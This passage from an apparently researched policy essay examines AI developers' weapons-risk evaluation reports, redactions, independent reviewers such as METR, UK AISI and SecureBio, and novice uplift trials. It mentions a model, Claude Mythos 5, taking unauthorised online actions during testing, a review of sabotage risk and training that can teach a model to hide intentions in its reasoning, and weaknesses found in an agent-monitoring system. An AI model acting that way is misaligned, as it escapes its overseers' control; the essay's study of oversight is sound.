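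Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues looked up human experts' published scores on the same six tests. Gemini outscored the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes the model look better by comparison. Even so, the expert scores made the results look more worrying, and Google DeepMind could have included them without helping an attacker.

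OpenAI's report had a subtler problem. On a virology test with one correct option per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. The test's designers later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI was not hiding anything, since it had disclosed the format and the designers had not yet published their recommendation. But a reader without specialist knowledge would not have guessed that the easier format might hide an improvement.

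### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. It published scores from a controlled trial on acquiring and planning a biological weapon, and from tests of virology, laboratory protocols and computational biology. It gave a threshold for many of these tests and, for virology troubleshooting, a human score for comparison.

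It left out a good deal. One private test had 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", and Anthropic published none of them, even in redacted form. As Reed and colleagues pointed out, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. The number of questions was still useful. If a model scores 60% on 33 questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{33}} \approx 0.17,$$

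or about 17 percentage points either way, so small differences between models on this test mean little. Anthropic did not label any error margins on its virology troubleshooting results. The threshold for its controlled trial also made no sense as published, as Ho and Berg had noticed.

A reader could reasonably conclude from the report that Anthropic had grounds for concern, but could not tell how much uplift Opus 4 provided. This was enough for Anthropic's decision, because the company was adding safeguards to its own product, bore much of the cost, and could relax the safeguards later. The same report would be a poor basis for banning another company's open-weight model. A developer can fail to rule out a danger simply by testing badly, so if that failure were sufficient grounds for a ban, worse testing would make a ban easier to justify.

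Anthropic also concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same report, remained below the level of concern and did not need the stronger safeguards. By the Frontier Model Forum's reasoning, Anthropic had less to hide here because it was claiming that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objected that Anthropic had not explained how it reached its verdict on Sonnet 4. Anthropic had shown that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

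OpenAI similarly did not explain why o3's test results put it just below the danger line. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By Stein-Perlman's account, o3 did well on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and matched or substantially beat experts on the other three. Anthropic gave no score for Opus 4 on one set of hacking tests, reporting only that it had generally done better than an earlier model.

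Another complaint was that developers don't try hard enough in testing to bring out what their models can do. Meta had reported low scores on some hacking tests, but when other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admitted to cherry-picking such examples because developers published too little for a systematic study. Even so, the examples show that a low score isn't reassuring unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to get a high one.

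Developers have given some answers. Anthropic noted that its scores on one set of AI research tasks were not directly comparable with the much higher scores obtained by METR, an independent evaluator, though according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic did not explain why. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's risk decisions as "a holistic process" that also considers threat scenarios and safeguards. Developers can also defend redactions by citing the Frontier Model Forum's warnings about hazardous details.

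The argument for holistic judgment is fair, because nobody yet knows exactly how a test score translates into uplift, and a rigid threshold could turn out to be wrong. But developers can explain a holistic judgment by naming the results that mattered most and describing what would have changed their minds. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish such a list in advance without being bound by it. Hazard is a weaker reason for secrecy here, since Stein-Perlman mostly wanted reasoning.

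### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI published much more about gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. Anyone could retrain the model, so testing only the released version would have missed the main danger. Wallace and colleagues therefore acted as an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes inserted by o3. For hacking, they trained it on practice challenges.

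The table shows how the retrained model compared with human experts on five biology tests.

| Test | Human comparison | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (consensus of experts) | Between the two |
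| Finding mistakes in published protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of the company's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Readers had enough information to disagree. Someone who thinks attackers mainly lack knowledge would worry about the first three rows, while one who thinks they mainly lack laboratory skill would find the last two reassuring.

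Wallace and colleagues relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the High level. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of their main biology tests and worse on the others. This is decent evidence that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3. But OpenAI had poorly explained why o3 was below High, so the conclusion that gpt-oss was also below High has the same weakness.

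The evidence that gpt-oss added little to the open-weight models already available was stronger. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and usually found at least one that came close. They had not retrained the other models and mostly tested them without web browsing, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. They also reported that gpt-oss did significantly better than the other models at finding mistakes in unpublished protocols, which counted against their conclusion. They warned that several releases could each add a small risk and together add a dangerous one.

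OpenAI withheld the retrained weights, its internal training data, most of the private test questions and the finer details of the training method. It gave some non-public details to three outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11. It declined three that the reviewers had marked urgent and published its reasons. In one of the three, the reviewers had asked OpenAI to run every test with a method that keeps the best of several attempts. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this and expected little further gain. Its paper gives some support for that expectation, since none of the extra methods OpenAI tried on hacking tasks added more than four percentage points.

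The detail also lets outsiders catch inconsistencies. In the paper, the retrained model narrowly beat o3 on the test of practical knowledge, but o3 came first in the model card. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference. The two documents also differ on whether any model completed a simulated network attack when given hints. Neither inconsistency changes the overall conclusions, but readers of a one-paragraph summary could not have noticed them.

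OpenAI was arguing for release, so it could show much of its evidence without describing a dangerous success. Someone who had found that gpt-oss could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have had to hide more, but could still have published the study design, the human scores, the error margins and the comparison with other open models. Outsiders can also retrain gpt-oss, which is a better check than any report. OpenAI's findings on hacking are weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

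### Marked gaps and silent ones

Imagine two reports on the same biology test, neither of which includes human experts' scores. One never mentions human experts. The other contains this note: "Twelve virologists took this test. We have removed their scores on each step because the scores would show which steps are hardest. UK AISI has seen them."

A reader of the report without the note cannot tell whether the developer tested any experts, forgot to report their scores, or hid them because the model scored higher. The note rules out some of these possibilities by disclosing that the comparison exists and roughly what is missing. It also gives a reason for the omission that readers can assess. They might object, for example, that the average score across all the steps would be safe to publish. The note also names someone who can confirm or deny it, so the developer risks being caught if it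 lies.

Anthropic's reports contain an example of an omission that was not marked. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company wrote that it no longer considered one set of biology tests hard enough to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, it did not repeat this warning for Claude 4 and reported only that the models were below the threshold. The company may have had a good reason, such as a change to the tests, but only readers who remembered the earlier report would have known to ask.

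Developers could make some omissions visible by naming every test they ran, including the private ones. Readers still would not see the private questions, but they would know the tests exist and could ask other developers how their models did on them.

The reason given for a redaction is useful only if it is specific. Readers would learn little more from "removed for security reasons" beside every gap than from gaps with no explanation. But a very precise note can be hazardous if it points an attacker to the step that matters. Most notes can avoid both problems by describing the type of information removed, roughly how much there was, and who has seen it.

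### The law on redaction

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to explain their redactions. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of that law, lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The section doesn't require the developer to show anyone that information, but an investigator could later ask for it. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A dishonest reason for a redaction might break this rule.

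This duty has a large gap. The section requires large developers to publish only "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results. A developer can leave the human scores or the error margins out of a short summary without redacting anything, and then it apparently doesn't have to explain the omission. California encourages developers to follow the industry's best reporting practices but does not require it. If developers had to either answer each question on a list such as STREAM or explain why they had not, readers could see many of these omissions.

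New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens cannot sue. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is a sensible attempt to write uplift into law, but it may let a developer decide privately that its model provides only textbook information and leave that judgment out of its report.

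The European Union relies more on its regulator. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that, under the transparency chapter of the EU's code, developers who sign up keep documentation on each model for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. The code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it. A regulator can ask follow-up questions that the public cannot, but the public then has to trust the regulator.

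Both state laws require the developer to publish its report before or when it makes the model available, so neither guarantees outsiders time to challenge the report before release. This matters most for open-weight models, because people may already have downloaded the weights by the time anyone has finished reading the report.

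## Who can examine hidden evidence on the public's behalf?

Readers of a redacted report can't see the missing passages, but a *trusted reviewer* may be able to. This is a person or body that sees withheld evidence and reports a judgment on it to others. Reviewers are most useful for questions that readers can't answer from published statistics, such as whether the step that a model helped novices with was a real obstacle. A virologist who had read the transcripts could answer that without naming the step.

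### What makes a reviewer's word informative

Suppose the seller of a house says that a surveyor inspected the roof and found it sound. The buyer learns something from this only if the surveyor would have complained about a bad roof. A surveyor who knows little about roofs, or whom the seller kept out of the attic, might miss rot. One who hopes for more work from the seller might play it down. The contract might let the seller suppress a bad report. Or the surveyor might have inspected only the front half of the roof, and the seller didn't mention this.

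Reviewers of hidden evidence can mislead the public in the same ways, so a reviewer's approval is informative only under certain conditions:

- the competence to recognise a mistake
- access to all the relevant evidence
- independence in pay and appointment
- freedom to publish a disagreement
- a stated scope, so that readers know which claims the reviewer checked

Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. For example, if an expert sees all the evidence but the developer can block criticism, the public will only read favourable reviews.

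A reviewer's likely bias depends on who chose them. A reviewer who relies on a developer has some reason to find its model safe, while one who works for a government that wants a restriction has some reason to find the model dangerous. Most outside reviewers today check developers' claims of safety. Very few people have the job of checking officials' claims of danger, which is the check that critics of release restrictions need.

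### Government testers

Government testers can see evidence that private evaluators usually can't, such as the Restricted Data that nuclear officials used to test Claude. Developers also give them models with the safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, which UK AISI reported publicly on 4 August. The report is decent evidence that UK AISI can publish unwelcome findings, because the incident reflected badly on the model and perhaps on the institute's own precautions. UK AISI has less control over its access to the model, which it lost in June when Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

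CAISI is also competent and has good access, but it belongs to the department that restricted Fable, and it doesn't seem to have published its own opinion of the model's safeguards. It can't do much to reassure critics about a decision by its superiors if those superiors also control what it publishes. A standing rule requiring CAISI to publish a short, dated statement of what it tested and concluded would help.

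### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR described its methods and terms in unusual detail, though the reviews did not cover weapons uplift.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and an unredacted critique by an internal Anthropic team. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but could interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or directly verify the company's estimates of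 how much effective computing power had gone into its models.

METR also assessed what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they hid anything relevant to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified on balance, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one, which ordinary readers could not have checked.

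The review also corrected a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

METR was more critical of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also pointed out that the lowest probability employees could choose on the crucial question was "<50%", so their answers were compatible with a risk of almost a half.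 METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including months of public use, but called the report's own evidence inadequate. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and acknowledged that it lacked expertise in such fields.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company also had a veto over a lighter review in October. It used neither veto. METR was allowed to say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lacked even this protection. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, so readers can't tell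 whether a company left because of a bad finding. METR itself warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

The terms improved in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

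METR published its most ambitious review on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

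METR could also compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

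Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

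The criticism of METR's appointment is fair, because METR needs access for its work and a developer that dislikes a review can invite someone else next time. Money is less of a worry, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's published disagreements suggest that the need for access hasn't silenced it so far.

### SecureBio's tests before release

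SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks, which relates much more closely to weapons. Under its published rules, SecureBio controls its own methods, discloses its funding and never accepts payment that depends on the results. It removes hazardous details itself. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information but have no right to hide poor results, and SecureBio must state whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

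In April 2026 SecureBio had about a week to test two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the company's biology filters switched off. One version outscored every human expert who had taken a 322-question virology test. SecureBio published the scores and described about 22 hours of conversations between its biologists and the models. When it quoted a refusal, it replaced the dangerous objective with a bracketed placeholder. It said it had not systematically tested how easily a determined user could get past the safeguards.

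OpenAI also gave SecureBio a version of a later model that was trained not to refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, this version usually found a way to get dangerous DNA sequences past a commercial screening program. SecureBio said the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker, but its summary doesn't name it. This gives readers some idea of the uplift without revealing the method. SecureBio also published a result unfavorable to OpenAI. With its normal safeguards, the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%.

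SecureBio's experts judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift". This is a professional opinion, because SecureBio did not compare people working with and without either model. A government that wanted to restrict a model would need to know more. If the additional evidence came from a secret uplift trial, SecureBio could probably review it better than METR could.

### Auditors required by law

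Developers choose whether to invite METR or SecureBio, but Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A legal duty prevents a developer from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but auditors may still depend on the companies they audit. Anthropic already faces this problem because it pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.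 Illinois auditors will need answers to both questions.

Annual audits are better for checking whether a developer follows its own safety rules than for deciding whether to release a particular model, because a company could publish an open-weight model the month after an audit.

### Cleared panels and legislators

A government can appoint outside experts, give them security clearances and let them publish their conclusions, as the United States did in 1993 when it asked cryptographers to examine a secret cipher. A panel of virologists could review secret transcripts in much the same way. The panel's value would depend heavily on who chose its members and on whether the government had to publish any dissent.

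Members of Congress can hear classified evidence because of their office, and they are independent of the agencies they question. The House chairs who investigated Chinese models, for example, published their own conclusions after classified briefings. But legislators rarely have the expertise to judge a biology transcript, and they have political interests.

Secrecy rules can also prevent a legislator from explaining an objection. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public can learn from such a warning that a well-informed person disagrees, but they cannot examine the basis for the disagreement.

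### Judges and security-cleared advocates

US judges can read disputed government records in private when someone sues under the Freedom of Information Act. The judge in Protect Democracy's lawsuit could read the seven-page framework and decide whether the exemptions fit. Judges can also order the government to release a document, a power METR does not have over Anthropic. But judges usually defer to officials about how much harm disclosure would cause, and the requester's lawyers have to argue about a document they haven't seen.

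British courts partly solve this problem with *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearances who see the secret evidence and argue for the person who isn't allowed to see it. Parliament introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security and later extended the system. Once special advocates have read the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they are helping without the court's permission.

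This would be a serious handicap in a dispute about AI. If the US government had defended its order against Fable in a closed court, an advocate could have asked whether other models could find the same software flaws, which turned out to be one of the most important questions. But Anthropic's engineers were best able to answer it, and the advocate might not have been free to ask them.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the British House of Lords considered control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the special advocate, though the government could still withhold its sources and the details. A similar rule for AI models might require officials to disclose the kind of task involved, how severe they thought the danger was, and which existing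 tools they had compared the model with.

The United States has a weaker version. The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance can appoint outside lawyers with security clearances in important cases, but they advise the court and do not represent the person under surveillance. An advocate is also useful only if there is a hearing, and Anthropic would have had few grounds to demand one because US law exempts export controls from most court review.

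### Separating the tester from the judge

The NSA helps set the classified threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models cross it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Mingyan Liu, objects that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which private organisations run under long-term government contracts. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres as assessors. The candidates include centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, both nonprofits, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. Cleared federal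 agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

This would clearly improve competence and access, but it would do less for independence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds the candidate centres at all four organisations, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that such centres' long-term ties keep them aligned with government priorities, while their independent status lets them be objective. Those two qualities may conflict when a centre has to contradict its sponsor. One remedy would be to publish a notice whenever the NSA overrules an assessor, without giving the technical reasons.

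The table compares the main examples. It omits the Illinois auditors, who have not started work.

| Reviewer | Competence | Access | Independence | Freedom to disagree | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on Mythos 5 | Strong on hacking | Model without hacking safeguards | Public body, but needs developers' cooperation | Good: reported an incident | Clear |
| CAISI on Fable | Strong on hacking | Old and new safeguards | Part of the department that restricted Fable | Doubtful: no published assessment | Unclear |
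| METR, October 2025 | Strong on sabotage | Unredacted report, but one interview | Invited by Anthropic | Fair: Anthropic reviewed the text but changed nothing | Clear; excludes weapons |
| METR, November 2026 | Strong on AI research | Eleven weeks inside | Unpaid, but invited | Good on conclusions, poor on evidence | Clear; excludes weapons |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong on biology | Version without refusals or filters | Invited by OpenAI | Good: published a poor result | Clear |
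| House chairs | Relied partly on others' tests | Classified briefings | Elected, with political interests | Good, except on classified details | Broad |
| British special advocates | Legal, rarely scientific | Secret evidence in the case | Act for the excluded person | Only inside the closed court | Clear |
| Proposed research centres | Strong on hacking | Classified tests | Funded by the department that contains the NSA | Not yet settled | Hacking |

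No reviewer in the table does well on every condition. SecureBio comes closest on biology, but it tested a model with the developer's consent. None of these reviewers has publicly checked a government's secret claim that a model is too dangerous to release.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer's access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

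The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

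Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send the evaluator something the company's rules forbid. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the rules and the messages.

Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now tell evaluators less. METR could still criticise the company afterwards. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week test in which two outside researchers found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. But evaluators can't ask about a problem they have never heard of. Developers could reduce the damage by making written agreements with evaluators in advance about what staff may share, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those terms.

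### Does the demand for trust just move to someone else?

A critic who doesn't trust a developer may see no reason to trust a reviewer chosen by that developer. This objection is largely right when the reviewer publishes only a verdict. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if the developer picks them all or if they see the same selected documents.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But Cotra argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders don't also have to trust their scientific judgment, and can learn which evaluators are competent. This is a good reason to publish as much as possible, though publishing works less well for weapons, because some of the evidence has to stay secret. METR's own November report also shows that commercial redactions can leave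 outsiders relying heavily on an evaluator's judgment.

Letting opposing sides each choose a reviewer can reduce how much the public must take on trust. Suppose officials claim that an unreleased open-weight model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The officials and the developer each choose a virologist. Both virologists read every transcript, and each publishes findings on whether the model's help was correct, whether a novice could have found it elsewhere, and whether the step is a real obstacle.

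If the developer's virologist supports the officials' claim, a critic can no longer dismiss it as the work of one side. If the two disagree only about whether the help was available elsewhere, the public at least knows what the dispute is about. Other biologists could then search the open literature, if the reviewers can describe the subject safely.

Under this arrangement, the government could still block a critic's nominee, because it usually decides who gets a security clearance. Few virologists understand both AI testing and biological weapons, and many of those who do probably know each other. Two honest reviewers can make the same mistake if the trial was badly designed. Each additional reviewer also creates another opportunity for a leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they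 had obtained nothing sensitive.

Two or three reviewers may therefore be better than ten. For open-weight models, the reviewers would also have to finish before the release date, and someone would have to choose a reviewer for developers who can't or won't take part. An association of open-source developers could make that choice, since its members would have good reason to pick a sceptic.

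## Can the danger be shown with evidence that is safe to publish?

Even if each side chooses a virologist to read the secret transcripts, the public has to take the virologists' word for what is in them. Testers can sometimes avoid this by measuring a dangerous skill with a harmless task and publishing everything they find. Where the evidence is dangerous, several technical methods let outsiders check part of it, straight away or once the danger has passed.

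### Growing a harmless virus

A *proxy task* is a harmless task that testers choose because it needs the same skills as a dangerous one. For example, testers can ask novices to make a harmless virus with a chatbot's help to learn whether the chatbot could help them make a dangerous one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Together they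 resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no protocols and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

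Some results suggested a benefit. About 69% of the people with models grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

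### The same skills on a screen

In a trial using models of the same generation, Zhang and colleagues found that the models made novices about four times as accurate. The trial involved 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, and novices had up to 13 hours for some sets. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them.

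Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio, says the researchers did the study only on computers to limit harm, because anyone misusing the findings would still have to do the work in the real world.

Other trials published by mid-2026 show a similar divide between laboratory and on-screen work. In one laboratory trial, ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and the trial found no significant difference. In an on-screen trial at Anthropic, biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic scenario. They scored 0.64 with AI models and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. Trials by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation in 2024 found no significant gains on screen, but they used much weaker models. Laboratory trials could likewise start to show gains as models improve. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial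 with experienced biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

### Does the harmless task predict the dangerous one?

Researchers can publish the result of a proxy task because the task is harmless, but that also lets anyone who dislikes the result deny that it predicts the dangerous case. Advocates of restriction can reasonably point out that a terrorist group might have more time than the eight weeks given to participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues, as well as a trained member and a newer model. Opponents can reply, also reasonably, that answering virology questions on a laptop is very different from growing a virus.

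A more realistic proxy would predict more about weapons, but its results would also be more hazardous. Hong and colleagues could publish a list of the stages at which their participants got stuck. If they had used a close relative of a dangerous virus, that list would have been more useful to an attacker.

The two sides could narrow the dispute by writing down before a trial what they would conclude from each possible result. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, which stopped them from choosing a flattering method later but didn't commit anyone else to an interpretation.

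A government laboratory could also measure how well a proxy works. Suppose it tests 20 models on a public set of harmless questions and a secret set of dangerous ones, and publishes only the correlation between the scores. If the correlation is high, a model that does well on the public set probably does well on the secret one. If it is low, both sides should stop citing the public set. Even with a high correlation, the prediction could be wrong for an unusual model. For example, a developer that removed dangerous virology from its training data might produce a model that did well on the harmless questions and badly on the dangerous ones.

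### Comparison with existing tools

Proxy tasks are more useful when testers also try them with tools that attackers already have, such as a search engine, free hacking programs and older open-weight models. The testers give each tool the same tasks, time and budget, then publish the success rates, which they can often do even if the tasks are secret. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it reran the Fable 5 findings on other models.

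Anthropic had also shown what Claude Mythos Preview could do by testing it on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Mythos Preview built a working attack 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these figures don't show how often either model could break into a real browser. But the difference is large enough to be good evidence of uplift over Opus 4.6.

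Carlini and colleagues then gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. The model chose 40 as promising and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. The researchers published two of the attacks in detail because fixes had been available for over a year. Any expert can try these attacks on an old version of Linux.

Old flaws are imperfect proxies because a model may have read about them in training. Carlini and colleagues admitted that Mythos Preview had sometimes referred to published instructions. New flaws avoid this problem, but publishing them before anyone has fixed them would be dangerous.

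### Public scores, private questions

Testers who keep their questions private should report scores for several well-known models, in addition to the details that STREAM recommends. If a private test ranks those models in roughly the same order as public tests, outsiders have some reason to believe that the private test works, though not that its questions are closely related to weapons.

An independent body could go further by keeping the questions secret and testing any model a critic submitted. A critic who believed a two-year-old open-weight model would score as well as a new one could then have that claim tested. The body would have to run the models on its own computers, since sending the questions to a developer's servers would reveal them.

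### How a hash works

A *hash function* is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits, called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash.

This allows someone to commit to a document without showing it:

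1. The author finishes the document and computes its hash.
2. The author publishes the hash, and other people keep dated copies of it.
3. When the danger has passed, the author publishes the document.
4. Anyone can compute the document's hash and compare it with the old one.

If the hashes match, the document existed by the date of the oldest copy and nobody has altered it since. A match does not show that anything in the document is true. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty".

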